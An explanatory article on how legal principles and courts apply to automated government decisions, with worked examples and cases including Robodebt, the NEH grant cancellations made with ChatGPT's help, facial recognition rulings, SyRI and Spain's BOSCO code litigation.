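# How legislatures, courts and regulators hold AI to the rule of law

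## What the rule of law requires, and how software comes to make public decisions

The rule of law is the principle that people with power must use it under public, general and stable rules, which independent courts can enforce even against the powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) recounts that ancient writers were already asking whether a city does better under its best man or its best laws. Aristotle thought one advantage of laws was that legislators make them slowly and in general terms, before anyone knows whose case will come up.

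For most of the time since then, public power reached ordinary people through another person, such as a magistrate, tax collector or clerk. Much of it now reaches them through software. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or partly, and governments use such decisions in important matters. In the United States, a Medicare programme uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care, and the digital rights group EFF (2026) has sued to get the records. South Africa used automated vetting for a relief grant that it launched in 2020. The country's High Court held the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, but the government has appealed and the Supreme Court of Appeal has not yet heard the case, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the register described in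 Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI.

### Form, procedure and rights

The best-known list of what the rule of law requires comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out eight requirements in the 1960s. Rules should be general, governing classes of people rather than one named enemy. They should also be public, prospective (in force before the conduct they govern), intelligible, consistent with one another, possible to obey, and reasonably stable. The eighth requirement, which Fuller called congruence, is that officials must act as the announced rules require.

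Nothing on the list concerns whether the rules are good. Joseph Raz, another philosopher, accepted this in a 1977 essay. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which the knife needs to work well whether a cook or a murderer is using it. He even granted that a legal system could institute slavery without violating the rule of law. Keeping the idea this narrow keeps it clear. If the phrase also covers democracy, human rights and social justice, it means little more than good government, and people can no longer use it to identify the particular wrong of a secret or retroactive rule.

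In *The Rule of Law*, a lecture he gave while a judge of Britain's highest court, Tom Bingham (2006) saw the logic of this view but rejected it. He held that a state that savagely persecutes part of its own people does not observe the rule of law, however detailed and duly enacted its persecuting statutes may be. His own list also has eight items, several of which go well beyond form. The law must protect fundamental human rights. People must be able to take a genuine dispute to court without prohibitive cost or inordinate delay. Ministers and officials must use their powers reasonably, in good faith, for the purpose for which the powers were given and within their limits. State procedures for deciding cases must be fair, so a person should learn the case against them and have an adequate opportunity to answer it. Bingham admitted that the edges of "fundamental human rights" are vague, but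 he thought people within one society would mostly agree on where they lie, and he left the courts to decide the rest. Philosophers who side with Raz expect less agreement, with everyone trying to add their favourite political ideal to the list.

Jeremy Waldron, also a legal philosopher, would add a list of procedural requirements to Fuller's list of formal ones. The prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, for example, were asking for a hearing, and well-drafted detention rules would have been little use to them without one. In Waldron's view, applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view that a fair procedure obliges officials to consider.

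This disagreement matters less for automated decisions than one might expect. A secret rule fails on both Fuller's list and Bingham's. The two accounts disagree about a rule that is clear, published and evenly applied but cruel, which software could apply flawlessly. Bingham would call the result a breach of the rule of law, while Raz would call it unjust but not a breach.

### The branches of the state, and two ways into court

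Under the separation of powers, a legislature makes the law, an executive (ministers, departments, agencies) carries it out, and courts decide what it means and whether anyone has broken it. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French jurist, gave the doctrine its classic form, and its defenders value independent judges above all because they can protect people from those who govern them. An agency that writes a rule, applies it with software and then decides the complaints does all three jobs.

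A person may be able to challenge an official decision in two ways. On an *appeal*, a higher body decides the case again, on the facts, the law or both. In *judicial review*, a judge examines only whether the public body acted lawfully. Sales summarises the usual questions in English law as whether the body stayed within its legal power, followed a fair procedure, and reached a decision within the range of reasonable responses. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales, a public body that loses may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully. New Zealand's judges take the same approach, according to Community Law's *Going to the courts judicial review*. Someone who complains that the agency got her income wrong therefore wants an appeal, while someone who thinks the agency should not have used the software at all probably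 wants judicial review.

### One claim, three kinds of software

Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, distinguishes programs that follow written instructions from programs that learn from data, and illustrates the first, simpler kind with a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills. In an invented version of this grant, an Act gives £300 to anyone over 66 whose weekly income is below £230. Mrs Hale is 71 and lives on a pension of £218 a week. Three weeks before she applies, she receives a single payment of £400 because the state underpaid her pension the year before.

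The simplest way to automate her claim is to write code that pays if the applicant is over 66 and her average weekly income is below £230. The Act doesn't specify the period for the average, so the programmer picks the last four weeks. Mrs Hale's average income is then (4 × 218 + 400) ÷ 4, or £318, and the program refuses her claim. Over a year, her average would have been (52 × 218 + 400) ÷ 52, or about £226, and the program would have approved it.

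Here the error was in the rule, but it could have occurred elsewhere. The pension office might have recorded the £400 twice, or someone might have typed the threshold as £203. The letter might give "income" as the reason and show no figures. When Mrs Hale telephones, the official may rely on the screen and tell her she is over the limit. A lawyer could have caught the error before launch by checking the code against the Act, or a caseworker by reading refusals before the letters went out.

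A *risk score* does not apply the Act's test. The agency gives a computer its past claims, with a record of which ones investigators found to be false, and the computer works out which features tended to go with the false ones. In the simplest version, each feature carries a weight and a claim's score is the sum. The weights act as a rule, although no legislature enacted them. Mrs Hale has recently moved house, applied on paper and has an irregular payment in her account, so her claim scores 74 out of 100. The agency holds every claim above 70 for investigation, and her money stops while she waits. Her score is based on past claims that resemble hers, and nobody has yet established whether hers is false.

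The agency's choice of cut-off determines how many honest people have their claims held. If 2,000 of 100,000 claims are false, and a cut-off of 70 flags 1,200 of those along with 4% of the honest claims (3,920), then more than three-quarters of the people whose claims are held are honest. The data can also skew the score, because investigators find false claims where they look for them. If they once concentrated on a particular town, the score will repeat that focus. The investigator who opens the file is best placed to correct a mistake, but she sees it under a "high risk" banner, and people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. Sales notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to determine which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, it would investigate.

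A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it is given. The agency gives it Mrs Hale's form, bank statements and covering letter, the department's guidance, and a prompt, which is a written instruction to summarise the claim and state whether the applicant qualifies. No line of code contains the income test. The closest thing to a rule is the wording of the prompt and the guidance, and the threshold may be no more than an undefined phrase like "flag doubtful cases". Mrs Hale's letter explains that the £400 was arrears, but the model produces a clearly written summary that reports it as £400 a month and recommends refusal. A badly scanned page could have led to the same result. A caseworker who reads the letter will notice the error, but one with forty files to close by Friday may read only the summary.

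Britain's Home Office uses language models in this kind of supporting role for asylum claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, examined one tool that summarises cases and another that searches policy documents. It found that the department does not tell claimants about the summaries, and that the department's experts checked 0.3% of those generated between April and July. The Home Office responds that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only assist them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Both accounts can be accurate, because a caseworker can decide every claim personally and still depend on a summary that nobody has checked.

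### Why software strains the principles

An official who misreads an Act and wrongly averages over four weeks gets her own cases wrong, but a colleague may get similar cases right, and the inconsistency gives someone a reason to ask why. The programmer's four-week average applies to every pensioner in the country at once. If 200,000 people apply and 3% of them had an irregular payment that month, 6,000 claims depend on a choice that the programmer may never have thought of as a decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged income, grew out of a similar choice.

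The four-week period may also not appear in any statute, regulation or leaflet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that citizens need laws in order to know what to do, and officials need them in order to know what to do about citizens. A secret law can guide officials very well even though it is useless for guiding citizens. Code likewise gives instructions for dealing with citizens, and it runs just as well if Mrs Hale never hears of it, so nothing in the system's daily operation pushes the agency to publish it.

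There may also be no official who knows why a claim failed. Sales gives three causes of such opacity. A supplier may hide the workings to protect its intellectual property, the people looking may be unable to read code, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. With a fixed rule, the difficulty is usually access or skill, and a programmer who opens the file will find the four-week rule. With a complex learned model, even the programmer may be unable to work out the reason, and then the department may be unable to defend the decision in court or explain it to Mrs Hale.

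Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that this would be a defect even if every decision came out right, because people also want to know what gives someone the right to decide about them, what the reasons are, and how they can object. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of what the governed accept. The argument gives governments a good reason to worry about trust, but it does not by itself make any decision unlawful.

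### The case for automation

The discussion so far compares software with a careful official, but not every official is careful. A tradition going back to the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey treats official discretion as the main threat to the rule of law. Bingham was milder but agreed that the looser a discretion is, the more room it leaves for arbitrariness. Anyone who takes that concern seriously should see some appeal in a program that applies the same rule to every claim.

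Sales argues that software can improve public decisions. In immigration or welfare, there are too many decisions for anyone to check each one against all the earlier ones, and officials act on whims and prejudices they do not notice. Software is faster and costs less, it can answer questions at any hour, and its designers can make it keep a record of what it did. Public Law Project worries about the lack of judicial scrutiny but also sees great potential for software to make decisions more accurate and transparent.

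Even Mrs Hale's refusal supports this view. Once somebody spots the four-week error, the agency can change one number, rerun every refused claim and pay the people it wrongly turned away, whereas nobody can rerun a judgment an official made last November.

Still, Sales mostly argues for these benefits rather than measuring them. His evidence on accuracy is a study of doctors who read heart scans with AI's help, not of officials deciding benefit claims. He also pairs each benefit with a risk: speed can bring rigidity, and an audit trail helps only if someone can understand it. The American scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defended discretion in 1969 because officials need it to do justice in individual cases, and a pensioner with one odd payment is such a case. The argument for automation looks strongest for fixed rules that the agency has published, and it weakens as the system gets harder to understand.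 A risk score is consistent, but it measures something that is not in the Act, and a language model may give different answers to the same question.

### What a claimant can ask

Many common law countries have no statute specifically for automated government decisions, though the EU has its AI Act. New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject in April 2026, when its justice minister asked for the review announced in the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The Law Commission of England and Wales included the topic in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

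So lawyers mostly ask old questions about the new systems. The first, which Sales calls fundamental, is whether the public body has the legal power to decide in this way at all. If it does, Mrs Hale will want its reasons, and perhaps to see the code. Lawyers also ask whether she had notice of the case against her and a real chance to have the refusal changed, whether she was entitled to a human decision, and whether the person who signed the letter could have disagreed with the software. They ask whether the system treats people like her worse than others, and which side has to prove it. Finally, they ask who can hold anyone to account, whether judges (some of whom now use AI themselves), legislatures or regulators, and whether any of them can act against the company that built the software.

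## Legal authority for using the machine

A public body needs *legal authority* to act, meaning a power given by a statute, a constitution or the common law, whereas a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. An act outside that authority is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and has no legal effect.

A public body can lawfully use software to decide a matter only if the law allows that body to decide it and to do so by software. The software must also apply the law as written.

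The statute usually makes clear who may decide. If the Act in Mrs Hale's case gives the decision to the pension office, a refusal from her electricity company has no legal effect, even if the company calculated correctly.

Some statutes also deal expressly with computers. In Great Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions for the minister, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has a similar provision and treats the computer's decision as the decision of the department's head. Where a statute is silent, lawyers have to argue from general principles. Nobody needs special permission to use a calculator, but it is harder to justify handing a program a judgment that the law entrusts to a particular person. (Lawyers also dispute whether a program's output is a decision that a court can review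 at all.)

Even with both permissions, the code may apply the law incorrectly. Mrs Hale's Act did not specify the averaging period, so the programmer who chose four weeks had at least an arguable case. The Australian government averaged income even though the country's social security law was much more definite about the period.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services set each payment accordingly. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid them over the year. From 2015 the department used a program, which the public came to call Robodebt, to compare that total with the earnings people had reported. Where the figures differed, the department wrote to the person, often years later, to ask for an explanation. If the person didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the program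 spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. She then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting that she had no earnings. The program divided A$13,000 by 26 and assigned A$500 to every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would have reduced each payment by A$200, so the program recorded an overpayment of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, although she owed nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty, here another A$260.

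The same method gives the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. But people who spend part of a year on benefits are likely to have uneven earnings.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, the rate of these benefits depended on income in each fortnight, and a person owed a debt only if the department had paid more than that rate. An annual total does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish a debt on its own. The department could recover overpayments, and Parliament had allowed it to use computers, but it had no power to demand money on the assumption that a person's income was the same every fortnight.

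Officials had already sometimes done the averaging by hand. But the program removed most of the checking by staff, and the department's reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the Act. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department kept averaging and did not appeal. An appeal might have produced a published ruling from a higher level.

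The government gave way only when people sued in the Federal Court. Deanna Amato was contesting an alleged debt of A$2,754, and the government had already put her tax refund towards it. In November 2019, shortly after the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. It declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have shown that she owed that amount. It also found no basis for the penalty or for taking the refund. The declaration covered only Amato's debt. Because the government consented, no judge heard full argument or wrote a reasoned judgment on the scheme.

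In May 2020 the government promised refunds totalling A$721 million to the other people affected. That November it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, without admitting liability. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid some A$751 million. The A$112 million, which also had to cover legal costs, came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

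A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, then examined why the scheme had lasted so long. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the advice that the law would have to change. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. Her 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automation in government services, which would require departments to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

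A royal commission cannot award compensation, but lawyers for the group used its evidence to appeal against the earlier settlement, arguing that the inquiry had shown that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

The unlawful step in Robodebt was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, so seeing the problem required no understanding of machine learning. The department had the code, the statute and its lawyers' advice, but stopping the scheme still took about four years and a court case.

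### The humanities grants

The Australian department was at least the right body to decide whether someone owed a debt. In 2026, a US court found that people with no power over a set of grants had used ChatGPT to help cancel them.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Congress gave the agency's chair the power to award them, but the chair must normally wait for the recommendation of a council of private citizens. In April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and organisations received notices ending grants worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

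Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had set up by executive order, ran the process. Neither had experience in government or in reviewing humanities projects. NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president's orders opposed. Fox ran his own keyword searches for terms including "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable.

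Fox used ChatGPT for these. He submitted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual reply of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then giving a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications.

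The question was so broad that ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because the work "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list. DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40.

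Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects with no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds, one of which was that DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress had given it none, and the president could not supply it by executive order. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decisions. McMahon found that McDonald's signature did not make the decisions his, citing the emails and his inability to explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

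Another ground was the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The government need not fund every opinion, and Congress may decide which subjects to fund. But DOGE withdrew existing grants because it associated the projects with a viewpoint it disliked. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because of the DEI label. It ended others because the previous administration had awarded them, which she treated as discrimination based on political association.

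The remaining ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the state. For example, ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to hold a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans, but no for a grant to run a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature. US courts let government classify people by race only if it has a compelling reason and uses narrowly drawn means. McMahon found no such justification, and held that the distinctions would have failed even the most lenient test.

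The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected that argument, holding that classifications the government adopts from AI are its own for constitutional purposes. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. In his testimony, Fox defended several of the answers, including one about a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans, which he said was DEI because it focused on a single race.

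That principle will matter well beyond these grants, but the ruling does not bar agencies from using ChatGPT. The lack of authority would have been just as serious if Fox had read every application himself. The prompt was a separate problem, because the statute does not make a connection with DEI a reason to cancel a grant. Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture. McMahon did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that the process was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. That leaves open whether an official with proper authority could lawfully use one-line answers from a language model to sort grants by some neutral criterion.

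Her order requires the government to withdraw the notices and bars it from canceling the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. It does not require the government to pay the money immediately, and the agency may still administer the grants under lawful terms.

The litigation continues in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The plaintiffs filed their own appeal in August 2025, after McMahon had dismissed part of the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and the lead plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), announced that the court would hear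 argument on 29 May 2026.

### When code is an unpublished rule

Fox applied a prompt of three short sentences to more than a thousand grants. If he had put the same question in a memo telling staff how to sort the grants, most people would have called it a rule. Software contains many instructions like this. Legal systems often require officials to publish a rule, or even to consult the public, before they apply it.

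A program that pays Mrs Hale if her weekly income is below £230 does not count as a new rule, because it only repeats what her Act provides. The four-week averaging period is different, because it can determine the outcome of a case and she cannot find it in the Act or anywhere else. The same can be true of the weights in a risk score. A useful test is whether the law would require the agency to publish the instruction if it appeared in a circular to caseworkers. If so, it is hard to see why putting it in code should make a difference.

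Arkansas pays for carers to help people with severe disabilities at home so that they don't have to move into nursing homes. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to set the weekly hours of care. That year the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgment with an algorithm. The nurse now asked a standard set of questions, a program used the answers to place the person in a group, and the group determined the hours. Many people lost hours of care although their condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several others sued.

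Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice of a proposed rule and allow time for comment. The department published a notice about its new programme without disclosing that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against use of the system. It agreed that the claimants were likely to show that the department had not adopted the rule properly, and that losing care would do them harm that money could not repair.

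This early ruling was about procedure. The judges did not hold that the algorithm was inaccurate or that a state may not use one to set hours of care. The trial judge issued a final ruling against the department in 2018, but the department could still adopt an algorithm by the proper procedure, and the state later moved to a different assessment system. The temporary order was still valuable to the claimants because they could obtain it without first proving what was wrong with the formula.

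English law reaches a similar result on different grounds. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully when it used a secret policy, which contradicted its published one, to detain foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences. People need to know which policy officials are actually using so that they can argue that it should not apply to them. The same reasoning would readily apply to code that departs from an agency's published guidance, though *Lumba* did not involve software.

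Publication cannot remedy a lack of legal authority. The debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been just as unlawful if the government had printed the formula on every letter, because a department cannot change an Act by publishing a different rule.

### Facial recognition and the vague policy

A policy can be public and comply with every statute, yet still leave officials free to do almost as they like. British courts have addressed this in two cases on live facial recognition. Police cameras scan the faces of people in a public place, and software converts each face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to approach the person.

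Scanning a face in this way interferes with private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A state may interfere only "in accordance with the law", and judges take this to mean that having some legal power is not enough. The rules must also be accessible, and clear enough to let people foresee how officials will use them and to guard against arbitrary decisions. A published police policy can help meet that standard.

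Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a claim after South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018, once in a shopping street before Christmas and once near a protest at a defence exhibition. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in his favour. The force's policy did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras, which left too much to individual officers' judgment. The court also found fault with the force's data protection impact assessment and its inquiries into possible bias by race or sex. But it rejected the argument that the force's use of the cameras had been disproportionate, and it did not require a new Act of Parliament, so the police could correct the main defect by writing a better policy.

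London's Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy in September 2024, and two people challenged it. Officers had stopped one of them, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the cameras discourage people from joining protests. On 21 April 2026 two High Court judges dismissed their claim.

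According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows police to use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It also sets detailed criteria for the watchlists. Before each deployment, a decision-maker must consider whether it is proportionate, taking into account its possible effect on lawful protest. The Court of Appeal had found these kinds of limits missing in South Wales.

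Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. The legal blog Inforrm explains that the police lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if its score is in the top 25% for its police command area. Because the threshold is relative, some hexagons will always qualify, however little crime an area has. The police may also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants considered so subjective that it let officers choose almost any busy place. The judges read the phrase as the organisation's collective, evidence-based knowledge, used alongside the data, rather than one officer's hunch.

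The claimants also wanted to show how much of London the policy covered, but the judges refused to admit expert reports on the subject. The judges had to decide whether clear rules governed the use of the power, and a very wide power can still be lawful if such rules exist.

The judges took from *Bridges* the principle that how precise those rules must be depends on how intrusive the measure is. According to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, they were not persuaded that the technology had changed significantly since that case, and they contrasted live facial recognition with bugging and DNA sampling. They declined to speculate about permanent cameras, such as those in the London district of Croydon.

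The ruling for the police was narrow because the claimants left many issues out. They accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition and that its use was not unlawful in principle. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether the police needed to scan so many faces to find the people they wanted. They also did not challenge the use of the cameras at major events as such, or bring a claim under the statutory duty on public bodies to consider equality, although they raised concerns about the effect on ethnic minorities. They suggested that the police had reused a watchlist in different places, but CMS reports that they had not properly pleaded the point, and the judges declined to rule on it.

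Thompson's claim concerned only the policy that the judges upheld, which the police adopted about seven months after officers stopped him. He has since indicated that he intends to appeal, according to Inforrm.

### When a statute is not enough

The Dutch government had obtained the kind of legislation that many critics of police facial recognition ask for. Since 2014, a statute and a decree under it had allowed public bodies to combine their records on residents in a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). The records could cover work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and much else. Software compared them with a risk model and picked out people whom officials might investigate for fraud. So there was little doubt that parliament had approved both the bodies that used the system and their use of software.

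Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 because it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting private life. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. Residents did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them, and the judges could not check how it worked. They were also concerned that its use in poorer districts could reinforce bias.

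This argument was about proportionality, which Thompson and Carlo had left out. The Dutch judges did not need to decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as "law" under the Convention, because it failed either way. A government can therefore write its rules carefully, have parliament approve them, and still lose because they permit too much interference for the safeguards in place.

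The ruling came from a court of first instance and did not prohibit risk scoring in general. The Dutch state did not appeal. The legislation lost its binding effect because the Dutch constitution requires judges to set aside a statute that conflicts with certain treaty rights. British judges cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. If they found the same fault in one, they could declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

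## Reasons, explanations and access to the code

People who want to challenge an automated decision often run into the kind of secrecy that surrounded SyRI, and it is not always obvious what they should ask for. They could ask for the *reasons* (the legal and factual grounds that justify the decision), an *explanation* (an account of how the system produced its output), the data the system used about them, or the source code (the instructions that programmers write and the computer carries out).

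### One refusal, four documents

Suppose there were three mistakes in Mrs Hale's claim: the four-week average, a duplicate record of her £400 payment, and an income limit typed as £203 instead of £230. The program therefore put her income at (4 × 218 + 800) ÷ 4, or £418 a week.

| Document | What Mrs Hale would read | Mistake she could find |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "Your average weekly income over the last four weeks was £418. The limit is £230, so you do not qualify." | The four-week period, which is not in the Act |
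| Explanation | "The program adds up every payment from the 28 days before a claim, including one-off payments, and divides by four." | The same period, and the fact that it affects every pensioner with an irregular payment |
| Data | Four payments of £218 and two of £400, both on the same day | The duplicate payment |
| Source code | `if age > 66 and weekly_income < 203: pay(300)` | The mistyped limit |

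The letter gives the right limit because somebody drafted it separately from the code. If Mrs Hale uses her bank statement to prove there was only one £400 payment, her average drops to £318 and the program refuses her again. If she then persuades the agency to average over a year, her average falls to about £226. The program still refuses her, because £226 is more than the £203 in the code, and the new letter says that £226 is above the limit of £230. She then knows that something is wrong, but only someone who reads the code, or runs invented claims through the program, will find out what.

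Code is much less useful if the agency uses a model trained on past claims. The file would contain instructions for running the model and perhaps millions of numbers, none of which is an income limit. An expert could use the file to test the model, but Mrs Hale's adviser could not find the mistake by reading it.

The information a person can obtain about a decision depends on where they live. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes do, and judges often require reasons where they are needed for fairness. Spain's administrative procedure law requires reasons for many kinds of decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems. None of these rights expressly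 covers source code, so people seeking it have mostly relied on freedom of information laws.

### BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. A household applies to its electricity supplier, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program that the energy ministry provides. BOSCO checks the details against official records and returns one of three results: the applicant meets the conditions, does not meet them, or could not be checked. It gives a reason only when it could not check the applicant, so a household that it rejects has no way of finding out why.

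Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, began hearing from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes one of these rejected applicants, a retired widow who was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the ordinary limit. Civio also found that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not.

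According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), 1.1 million people were receiving the discount, out of 5.5 million who might have qualified. The previous government had expected 2.5 million to receive it. FSFE's figures are 1.5 million out of an estimated 4.5 million. Civio blamed a complicated application process as well as the software, so these figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

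In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about access to information, ordered the release of everything except the code. The ministry then handed over a "functional analysis" describing what the program does, and test cases showing how it should treat different kinds of applicant. Civio went to court for the code and lost in 2021 and again in 2024. The first judge thought the two documents showed well enough how BOSCO worked. In his view the ministry made the decision and the program was only a tool, so an applicant who was turned down could challenge that decision.

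Spain's Supreme Court disagreed in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (11 September 2025) and ordered the state to give Civio the code. The duty to give reasons also applies to automated decisions, and the judges observed that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions lie in the parameters of its code. No one can check whether a program works as intended from a description of what it is meant to do. The judges also noted that a mistake in an automated system multiplies, and that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked properly.

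One of the state's two main objections was intellectual property. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO itself for a public task outside the market, because the law required it to. The judges thought the state could easily limit any remaining risk by making Civio sign an undertaking about how it would use the code or about keeping it confidential.

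The other objection was security. A ministry official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security records, or even to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that publishing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The Supreme Court could not reopen these findings of fact, but it could review the legal conclusions drawn from them. It reasoned that if a risk common to every program were enough, no public body would have to release any code. The transparency statute instead requires officials to weigh the interests in each case, which the lower courts had not done. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also make software safer, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no applicants'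 personal data, and the state itself had called the program merely auxiliary, which made it hard to argue that the danger was grave.

The judges held that transparency may "sometimes" require access to source code, so the ruling does not open all government software. They based their decision on the facts of one case, including the public importance of a benefit for people in energy poverty. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so its code can be compared with the regulations line by line. A ministry that bought its program from a company could raise a stronger intellectual property objection. The ruling concerned only access to the code and did not give anyone the discount.

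At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the source code, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. The case files listed in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but no source code.

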